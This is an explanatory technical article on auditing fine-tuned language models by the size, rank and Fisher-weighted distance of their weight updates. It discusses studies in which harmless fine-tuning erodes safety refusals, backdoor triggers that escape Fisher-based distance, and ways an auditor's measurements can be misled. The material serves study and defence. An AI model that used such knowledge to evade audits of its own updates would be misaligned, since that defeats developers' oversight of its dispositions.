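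The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For a LoRA adapter, it can't exceed the rank *r* that the trainer chose, so it mostly reflects that choice. For full fine-tuning, it is almost always close to the maximum, because training changes the weights at least slightly in nearly every direction. Researchers therefore use measures that take the sizes of the singular values into account. In the table, σ₁ is the largest singular value, *pᵢ* is the share of energy in direction *i*, and *qᵢ* is the singular value σᵢ divided by the sum of all singular values. The last column gives the result for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

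| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | about 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | about 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Squared Frobenius norm / σ₁², which equals 1/p₁ | about 2 |

The total energy in the example is 10² + 99 × 1², or 199. The strong direction holds 100 of that, so reaching 90% (179.1) takes another 80 directions, or 81 in total. Stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99. All five numbers are correct, and they range from 2 to 100 because the matrix has one strong direction and many weak ones. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 10% to 11% of σ₁ would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

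Three of the measures come from one expression, (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)), which counts the nonzero directions when α is 0, gives the participation ratio when α is 2, and approaches the stable rank as α grows without limit. Its value never increases as α rises, whatever the matrix, so an update's stable rank is expected to be lower than its threshold count, and interpreting any rank requires a baseline for comparison.

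### Fine-tuning compared with noise

In an October 2026 study, Altaf makes that comparison by computing each measure for a random matrix of the same shape. Even pure noise has a stable rank well below the maximum. For a random *m* by *n* matrix, it is about *mn*/(√*m* + √*n*)², which is 0.25 of the maximum if the matrix is square.

The study fine-tuned all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article scrambled. For each model, all runs used the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of training tokens. To represent noise, Altaf used the difference between two random initializations of the same model. The table gives averages over all attention and feed-forward matrices, as fractions of the maximum rank.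 The two rows on direct preference optimization (DPO) come from an experiment described below.

| Model | Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| | Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
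| | Code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| | Scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| | DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| | DPO, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| | Random noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
| | Base weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | Instructions | 0.951 | 0.755 | 0.439 | 0.145 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
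| | Wikipedia | 0.948 | 0.744 | 0.425 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| | Code | 0.963 | 0.751 | 0.432 | 0.183 | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| | Scrambled text | 0.863 | 0.629 | 0.275 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| | Random noise | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.659 | 0.668 | 0.354 | 0.5% |
| | Base weights | 0.982 | 0.841 | 0.562 | 0.488 | 0.140 | 1.6% |

By the threshold count, the instruction update on Qwen has 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for noise. Its stable rank, however, is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measures describe the same spectrum, which has a few strong directions and a long tail that holds most of the energy. Descriptions of fine-tuning as "nearly full rank" and as "concentrated" may therefore refer to the same finding.

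We cannot tell from the stable rank of the update whether a model has learned to follow instructions. On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005. On SmolLM2, they differ by more than a change of random seed can explain, but the value for instructions falls between the other two. Stable rank also depends on the amount of training. When Altaf trained Qwen on code for as many steps as on instructions, which took more than twice as many tokens, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114.

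Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, although a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly push the model toward frequent words, but other fine-tunes did that too, and the result remains unexplained. Scrambled text also moved Qwen about as far as real Wikipedia text did, with Frobenius norms of 12.3 and 12.1. Using low stable rank to identify a small, deliberate edit would therefore have wrongly selected the scrambled-text run.

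The two DPO runs come closest to a test of dispositions. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. A matched control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half, so there was no overall preference to learn. On pairs held back from training, the first model favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance. Yet the two updates had nearly the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055) and the same Frobenius norm (1.37). This was one small model with modest preference learning, and a stronger preference might produce a larger difference in these measures.

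The direction of the update distinguished the runs to some extent. A second run on real preferences, with a different seed and mostly different pairs, had a cosine of 0.084 with the first real run and 0.001 with the control. Both values are small, but in a space of hundreds of millions of dimensions, two unrelated updates would be almost exactly perpendicular. Altaf is cautious about the comparison because the two real runs shared 16% of their training pairs and there was only one control run.

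Some researchers measure the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, instead of the rank of the update. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues did this in 2025, found that the effective rank barely changed, and took it as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where the effective rank changed by 0.13%, and then added a random update of the same size as the real one to the base model. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from about 60% to about 5%. The real update had produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. Because the effective rank stays nearly the same whether an update of this size improves the model or badly damages it, it can't show whether post-training is superficial or deep.

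The pattern of a few strong directions and a long tail also held in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was 91% to 99% of the maximum, while stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. But the mismatched OLMo pair, whose two models don't even share an initialization, had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning update. An auditor who subtracted the wrong base would therefore get a spectrum that looks ordinary.

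### Rounding and the dispute over sparse updates

Developers usually store and run models in bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the general threshold at about 1/256 of the weight's size. Its experiments used a learning rate of 0.000003. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical step in those experiments was about 20 times too small to change a weight near 0.02.

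If the software keeps a master copy of the weights in the more precise float32, small steps accumulate there until they are large enough to show up in bfloat16. If the weights exist only in bfloat16, each small step is lost. Altaf's first runs kept the weights only in bfloat16, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed. The "update" the study first measured was largely an artifact of rounding, and Altaf repeated the runs with float32 weights.

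In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained the same model with and without a master copy of the weights at three learning rates. Without a master copy, 99% of the weights could not move at the lowest rate, about 90% at the middle rate and 36% to 46% at the highest. At the two lower rates, runs with a master copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as runs without one on the same data. Two suppliers could therefore follow what looks like the same recipe and deliver updates of very different lengths.

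Rounding is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which they defined to include preference optimization, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. They argued that reinforcement learning concentrates on a small subnetwork, chiefly because the model trains on answers close to those it would already give. They then repeated two of the runs, training only the subnetwork. The resulting models matched the fully trained ones in more than 90% of the weights and did at least as well on average in tests.

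Their method counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing of bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001, for example, can move to the next bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its value was exactly the same, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but the difference was smaller on some models and largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning.

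Miahi and Belilovsky then looked at individual steps. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust a weight, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. They attribute this to the low learning rates that keep reinforcement learning stable, which make most updates too small to change a weight stored in bfloat16. This fits the float32 runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, where the sparsity vanished. It also fits *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which found little sparsity in float32, more in 16-bit formats and most in an 8-bit format during reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, as expected if small updates add up.

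Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is only part of the explanation. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the base model's structure influences which weights visibly change. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the weights without changing the model's function, which supports their explanation. It also means that the set of changed weights, like distance, depends on how the base model happens to encode its function.

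The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning leaves more stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, and that the pattern is not random. But a result like "only 10% of the weights changed" mostly reflects step size, training time and number format. The repeated runs by Mukherjee and colleagues are also less surprising if most of the frozen weights would have rounded back to their old values anyway, since freezing them would then change little.

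Their other finding, that the updates are 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank, needs similar care. For each released pair, Altaf estimated the strength of the strongest direction that rounding error alone could create. Only 13% of the directions in OLMo 2 1B's preference stage and 3% in its reinforcement learning stage were stronger than that, so rounding may account for much of the apparent rank of those updates.

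Rounding can change a model's behavior as well as its measurements. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied systems that train a float32 master copy while a bfloat16 copy generates the practice answers. In one experiment on 64 logic puzzles, a single training step with a learning rate of one millionth raised the float32 model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 model stayed at 19% for three steps. The Frobenius norm of such a step would be only about 0.04 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, even if every weight moved by the full learning rate. A gain that sudden probably comes from the model using an ability it already had, so it is closer to a change of disposition than to a new skill.

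The same study found that a saved float32 checkpoint could score 12 to 50 points lower than the bfloat16 copy made from it. An auditor therefore needs to know which copy users will get, since it may be that nobody runs the more precise float32 version.

### Equal norms, different behavior

The random update that ruined Qwen3-0.6B shows that two updates of equal size can have opposite effects. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found a similar contrast using training instead of added noise. They froze the *A* matrix of a LoRA adapter and trained only a fixed number of entries in *B*, for example 10,000 in an adapter with about 20 million parameters. They chose the entries either at random or by their gradients on a few dozen examples, favoring those with gradients that were large or consistently pointed the same way. They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement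 learning that scores several answers to the same problem against each other.

The change in predictions was measured as the overlap between the base and fine-tuned models' 25 most likely next tokens at each position in 100 mathematics problems. Training randomly chosen adapter entries produced norms similar to those from training selected entries, but it hardly changed the model's predictions or accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 9.5% of GSM8K before training and 9.8% after training random entries, compared with 64.2% after training selected entries and 62.8% with a full LoRA adapter. The norms are those of *B* alone, which are a reasonable stand-in for the norm of the update here because *A* stayed frozen in both cases.

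The choice of entries mattered much less in supervised fine-tuning. On seven benchmarks, the same model went from 53.0% to 61.6% with random entries and to about 62% with selected ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to the gradients, which in supervised fine-tuning point in much the same direction from step to step, so almost any set of weights makes progress. Under GRPO, successive gradients were nearly perpendicular, and most weights moved back and forth, which adds to the norm without improving the model much.

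The amount of behavioral change per unit of distance also varies by orders of magnitude between stages of training, which ranking the stages by distance alone would not show. Shiromani used an approximation that holds for small steps to calculate the ratio between the change in a model's outputs, measured in KL divergence, from released updates and from random updates of the same length. For long stretches of pretraining, the ratio was about 1. It was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning, 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning, and 378 to 22,570 for direct preference optimization. Yet preference optimization typically moved the weights by a thousandth of their length or less, compared with about 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

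A conversion factor for each method would not fix this, because the ratio can vary within a method. In Shiromani's own runs with float32 master weights and standard training objectives, the ratio fell during both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. For preference optimization, it also depended on the training objective and the batch size. When both recipes started from the same model and moved it the same distance, a plain recipe gave a ratio five to six times lower than the developers' published recipe did.

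### Taking an update apart

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the few strongest directions in an update account for its effect on behavior. They used LoRA adapters of rank 64, one from preference training on tasks with short, direct solutions and another from preference training on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They called the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update the head and the remaining directions the tail, and loaded each part into the base model separately. They scored each version on six sets of synthetic problems with checkable answers.

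The tail alone had almost no effect. Its scores differed from the base model's by an average of 0.5 percentage points in the direct run and 0.9 in the reasoning run. The head alone changed behavior a great deal but did not reproduce the effect of the full adapter. In the direct run, on problems like those in training, the base model scored 16.1% and the head alone scored 0.7%, but adding the tail to the head, which gives the full adapter, raised the score to 22.6%.

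Zhang and colleagues also combined the head from one run with the tail from the other. They report that the mixed adapters behaved like the run that supplied the head. Comparisons with the head alone clearly support this, with average differences of only 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points. Comparisons with the full adapters support it less clearly. The mix with the direct run's head was 18.3 points from the full direct adapter and 18.7 from the full reasoning adapter, nearly the same distance. A fairer reading is that adding the other run's tail to a head changes its behavior little, while adding the head's own tail can change it a lot.

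Training gave a similar result. When the researchers kept only the head after each step, the direct run scored 16.3% on problems like those in training, compared with 27.8% without the restriction and 13.9% for the base model. Keeping only the tail left the score at 13.9%. An auditor who inspects only the strongest directions may find the source of most of the visible change, but can't assume the rest is noise. The tasks were artificial and tested problem-solving, so it is an open question whether a disposition such as flattery or deception is split between head and tail in the same way.

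In another run from the same study, effective rank hardly changed while the update grew. Between steps 31 and 837, the largest singular value rose from 0.0014 to 0.0170, while the effective rank fell from 43.6 to 42.0. All five rank measures are designed not to depend on overall scale, so they can't show how far training has gone.

### Size and rank as evidence about dispositions

If the stored weights and the surrounding software are all identical before and after fine-tuning, the model's dispositions have not changed. This is the only firm conclusion that the size of an update supports. A very small update does not guarantee that dispositions stayed the same, as the single step on the logic puzzles shows. A nonzero update does not prove that they changed, since the fine-tunes of Qwen3.8-27B in EMERGE had working adapters but no measurable shift in behavior. Update norms also predict forgetting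 poorly, and in the matched runs by Bao and colleagues, the length of the update separated harmful from harmless training with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

Rank adds little information beyond distance. Swapping half the labels changed what the model learned about people's preferences but left the size and singular-value spectrum of the update almost the same. An unusual spectrum is also not a reliable sign of a more harmful disposition, because the most unusual update in the study came from training on scrambled text, which taught the model almost nothing. The directions of the update are more promising, and some researchers interpret individual singular vectors as behaviors. That requires knowing what the directions do, which rank doesn't show.

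Size and rank are more useful for checking an audit's inputs. A cosine can show that the auditor has the wrong base model, and the share of unchanged weights can show that rounding has erased much of an update. An auditor can also use size to test a supplier's account of the training. Shiromani twice repeated the published preference-optimization recipe for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and both updates were within 1% of the released update's length. An auditor who knows the claimed recipe, data and number format could do the same and treat a clear mismatch as a reason to ask questions. A match would not rule out a problem, because an update trained on the same prompts with different labels can have the same length.

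## Fisher information: weighting a change by its effect on outputs

A weight norm gives equal weight to changes in every direction, although some directions affect a model's answers far more than others. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small weight change in each direction. An auditor can use it to estimate the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs without running the fine-tuned model.

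Let p(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. The gradient ∇log p(y | x) lists, for each weight, how fast the log-probability rises as that weight rises. Multiplying this list by its own transpose gives a square table with one row and one column per weight, and the Fisher matrix is the average of these tables:

F = E[ ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ ]

The responses come from the base model itself. The prompts come from whatever set the researcher chooses.

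### From a small update to a divergence

Near the base model, the forward KL divergence (the average of log p_base(y) − log p_fine-tuned(y)) depends on its value, slope and curvature at Δθ = 0.

The value is zero because the two models are identical there. The slope is −E[∇log p]. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, averaging it with weights *p* gives Σ∇p, the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the slope is zero too.

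The curvature is −E[∇²log p]. Differentiating ∇p/p once more gives ∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ∇log p · ∇log pᵀ. The first term averages to zero for the same reason as before, and the second, with its sign reversed, averages to F. That leaves

KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a compact version of this proof in *Where to Adapt Matters*. They show that the error shrinks faster than the squared length of the update, so doubling a small update roughly quadruples its divergence.

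Suppose a model has two weights, and F has 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 changes the outputs by ½ × 1 × 0.01, or 0.005 nats. Moving the second by the same amount changes them by 0.0000005 nats, a factor of 10,000 less. In a real model, the most sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and they usually mix many weights.

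The formula also handles small reparameterizations correctly. In the earlier ReLU example, raising the incoming weight from 1 to 1.01 and lowering the outgoing one to about 0.99 leaves the output unchanged, and the two contributions to ΔθᵀFΔθ cancel. The larger move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) also leaves the output unchanged, but extrapolating from the slopes at the starting point gives a change of 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 for an input of 1. The formula is a local approximation around the base model and can be badly wrong for larger weight changes.

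F also depends on the prompts. If a weight matters only when a backdoor trigger appears, its entries in F are close to zero on ordinary prompts, so changing that weight adds almost nothing to the distance. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed Fisher matrices for the same model on harmful requests paired with refusals and on science questions paired with correct answers. Among the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the network, the largest made up 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science, and the gap was wider in some late layers (72% against 22% in one). A reported Fisher-weighted distance is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompts used to compute F.

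### Why a near-certain refusal looks insensitive

Suppose a model refuses with probability *p* = sigmoid(w) = 1/(1 + e^−w), where *w* is a single weight. At w = 4, *p* is 0.982. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance, so the Fisher information is F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), or 0.0177. The table compares the formula with the exact KL divergence. The last row starts from a more firmly trained refusal.

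| Starting *w* | Lowered by | Refusal afterwards | ½ΔθᵀFΔθ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.0088 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.0023 | 0.69 |

Fisher information is low when a disposition is nearly certain, because a small change in w then has little effect on the outputs. At w = 4, F is 14 times smaller than at w = 0, where the model refuses half the time. The more firmly a developer trains a refusal, the smaller F becomes and the more the formula understates the effect of removing the refusal altogether. F doesn't measure how large a change in w would reverse the behavior.

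Guo and colleagues found something similar in real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until neither complied with any harmful request on their main test. This training lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix computed on refusals about 100-fold in most layers. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions, and the models complied with 60% to 86% of the harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, so the models had kept the ability to refuse but lost the tendency. The fine-tuning also lowered one Llama model's score on the MMLU exam by 14 percentage points.

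After the 100 instructions, the largest eigenvalue in a matrix of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for the science questions. Guo and colleagues interpret this sharpening as the mechanism of the collapse, in which late layers stop routing harmful requests to a refusal. The sharpening may instead be a result of the collapse, since in the one-weight example a drop in refusal from 0.98 to 0.50 raises F 14-fold with no other change in the model. They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusal over compliance. This only weakly supports their account, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the logits, whatever caused the change.

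### What the practical versions lose

A model with a billion weights has a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers combine several shortcuts.

The diagonal version keeps one number per weight, the average squared slope, and discards interactions between weights. Suppose a logit depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the logit unchanged, but the diagonal version still records a change. Raising both by 0.1 produces twice the divergence that the diagonal version estimates. If *n* such weights move together, it underestimates the divergence by a factor of *n*. This is a serious problem for fine-tuning, which moves many weights in a coordinated way.

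The empirical version uses fixed answers from a dataset instead of answers sampled from the model. It takes less computation, but its link to KL divergence is no longer exact. If every answer in the dataset is a refusal, the one-weight model has an empirical Fisher value of (1 − p)², which at w = 4 is 0.0003, about 1/55 of the true value. As the probability of refusal rises from 90% to 99%, the true value falls 9-fold and the empirical value falls 100-fold. Using fixed answers may account for part of the 100-fold drop that Guo and colleagues measured. They used refusals as targets and drew the prompts from the same set they used for their larger round of safety training, and a model has small slopes on answers it has just trained on.

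A block-wise version treats each layer or matrix separately and ignores interactions between them. It would count the small ReLU rescaling above as two changes if the two weights were in different blocks, even though the output stays the same.

Random projection shrinks each block further by multiplying its gradients by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, which can reduce them from millions of numbers to 4,096. This roughly preserves lengths and angles but adds noise. A Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even if the model is sensitive to more directions. Its "low rank" is therefore partly a result of the sample size, so comparing two prompt sets of equal size, as Guo and colleagues do, is more informative.

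### Does the weighting help?

The effect is easiest to see at the last step of the network, where the unembedding matrix turns the final activations into logits. There the Fisher estimate is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, with each token weighted by its probability. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "She poured the milk into the ___". Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a squared logit distance of 2ε² and a Fisher estimate of ε²/2. The same change to two implausible tokens gives the same logit distance but a Fisher estimate near zero.

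Xu tested this on ten base models by altering the final activations within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. In every model, these alterations moved the logits less than random alterations of equal length, yet they changed the predictions several times as much on average, measured by KL divergence. They replaced the most likely next token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for the random alterations. The results varied a lot, and in some models these alterations had the larger effect in only about half the documents.

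Xu then deleted 20% of the unembedding's directions. Deleting those with the smallest singular values raised the prediction loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than deleting random ones. Choosing directions by their Fisher estimate raised the loss less than random deletion in all ten models. Another method, which used no Fisher information and kept the logits as close as possible to their original values on typical activations, raised it even less in most of them.

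*MixSD* gives the corresponding comparison for weight updates. *MIXSD* (2026) describes fine-tuning three Qwen3 models on new facts and arithmetic rules by several methods, then comparing each update with the average drop on five general benchmarks. The squared length of the update correlated with the drop at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 in the three models. A Fisher alignment ratio correlated at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The ratio is

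R = (ΔθᵀFΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²) / (tr(F)/d)

where *d* is the number of weights and tr(F) is the sum of the diagonal of F. It compares the sensitivity along the update with the average sensitivity over all directions, so a random direction gives about 1.

The ratio R excludes the length of the weight change by design, so its success doesn't show that Fisher-weighted distance predicts forgetting. R multiplied by the squared length is proportional to ΔθᵀFΔθ, the quantity in the KL formula. For the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set of facts, this product is about 28 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and about 281 for a method in which the model learns from its own attempts. Yet supervised fine-tuning caused the larger benchmark drop, 39 points compared with 22. The Fisher matrix was also computed from examples of the same five benchmarks used to measure the drops, which favors the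 ratio. Like most tests of Fisher-weighted distance as a predictor of forgetting, this one measured abilities, not dispositions.

Using the weighting to prevent damage has had mixed results too. Pang and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with LoRA and penalized either plain or Fisher-weighted distance from the base model. The plain penalty preserved about two percentage points more commonsense reasoning in three of the models, but it also left the smallest model noticeably worse at mathematics. After training on code, the two penalties performed almost equally in three models, and the Fisher penalty did slightly better in the fourth.

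### The argument for a fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) uses Fisher information to try to explain why harmless fine-tuning so often weakens refusals. An update in a random direction should almost never weaken them, because in a model with 3 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, only about one part in 30 million of the update's squared length would lie in those directions.

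Springer and colleagues divide alignment into skills, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving accurate medical advice. Each skill has its own prompts and an ideal distribution of answers. A model's utility for the skill is the average log-probability it gives to ideal answers. They assume the base model matches the ideal distribution exactly, so the loss of utility after fine-tuning equals the forward KL divergence on the skill's prompts, which is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

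Let *M* be the space spanned by the *d* strongest eigenvectors of F, let *P* be the projection onto it, and let *g* be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the base model. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the *d* strongest eigenvalues is at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient hardly points into the sensitive space at the start: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
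3. **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the gradient turns toward the sensitive space: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The argument treats training as continuous movement downhill for a time *t*. For small *t*, the update is

Δθ = −t·g + (t²/2)·H·g + terms of order t³

Because of initial orthogonality, the first term contributes almost nothing inside *M*. Curvature coupling gives the second term a Fisher-weighted length of at least γt²/2 there, so movement in the sensitive directions grows with t². KL divergence grows with the square of that movement, so the loss grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

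A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this can happen. Let the refusal logit be 4 − v and the fine-tuning loss be −u − uv, with both weights starting at zero. At first the loss falls only as *u* rises, and *u* has no effect on refusal, so checking the first gradient would not reveal any effect on refusal. Once *u* is above zero, the loss also falls as *v* rises. After a short training time *t*, *u* is about *t* and *v* is about t²/2, so the KL divergence is about ½ × 0.0177 × (t²/2)², or 0.0022t⁴.

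If the gradient points into the sensitive space from the start, the loss grows with t² instead, which is faster than t⁴ at short times. The t⁴ law therefore describes damage that is slow at first and then accelerates. Springer and colleagues offer it as an explanation for refusals that seem to fail suddenly.

### The Overlap Score

To test their account, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random instructions from the Alpaca collection, and 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Three were "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and the Alpaca Top 100, harmless-looking instructions that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. The seventh, Pure Bad, contained 100 harmful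 requests with compliant answers.

For each weight matrix, the Overlap Score is

OS = (R·vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R·vec(ΔW))

Here vec(ΔW) is the update written as one long list, and *R* is now a random projection down to 4,096 numbers. F is the empirical Fisher matrix for that block, computed in the projected space from 100 safe answers. The score is a rough, block-wise version of ΔθᵀFΔθ. It isn't divided by the update's length, so a longer update in the same direction scores higher.

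Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
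| Mathematics (GSM8K) Random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the two kinds of bad advice and for Pure Bad than for the benign datasets. This is encouraging for a measure that needs no harmful prompts and no answers from the fine-tuned model. However, developers can't use it as a warning before training because it requires the finished update, although the paper suggests that the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix are enough.

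The Overlap Score did not clearly distinguish the Alpaca Top 100 from the benign datasets, even though full fine-tuning on these examples made both models about as harmful as bad advice did. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of topics in Alpaca could explain this. An auditor would need the score most for data like Alpaca, whose examples look harmless, whereas a person reading the financial or medical data could see that the advice is bad. The mathematics problems raise a similar difficulty, because the Qwen model fully fine-tuned on them was rated 3.42 even though Springer and colleagues report low overlap for the benign datasets.

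Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, although the Llama ratings varied widely, from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions that the base model's Fisher matrix does not cover, or that curvature matters more under LoRA, but they tested neither idea. The KL formula applies to any small update, regardless of the training method, so the failure suggests that these updates were too large for the formula or that the shortcuts discarded too much. Either problem would limit the score's value to an auditor, because LoRA is so common.

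Even an accurate high score would not necessarily indicate harm. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the strongest directions in the difference between base and aligned models, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of an update in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, for both mathematical skill and harmfulness. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed those directions from the update, skill and harmfulness fell together. They used singular vectors of weight changes rather than Fisher eigenvectors, but their result suggests that sensitive directions should not be treated as safety directions.

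### Is the collapse inevitable?

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their three conditions, which doesn't support their claim elsewhere that it is an intrinsic property of fine-tuning. Without curvature coupling, γ is zero and the argument gives no lower bound, so training may not move the weights along the sensitive directions. Without initial orthogonality, damage can start at once, but it then follows the t² rule. Without low-rank sensitivity, movement along a small set of directions doesn't account for the loss.

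Springer and colleagues tested only low-rank sensitivity, using matrices built from 100 examples. They did not measure orthogonality or coupling, and they say coupling would take too much computation to calculate. They report harmfulness only for finished models, so there is no curve to compare with t⁴. They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in their table the Llama model's score fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either SamSum or mathematics.

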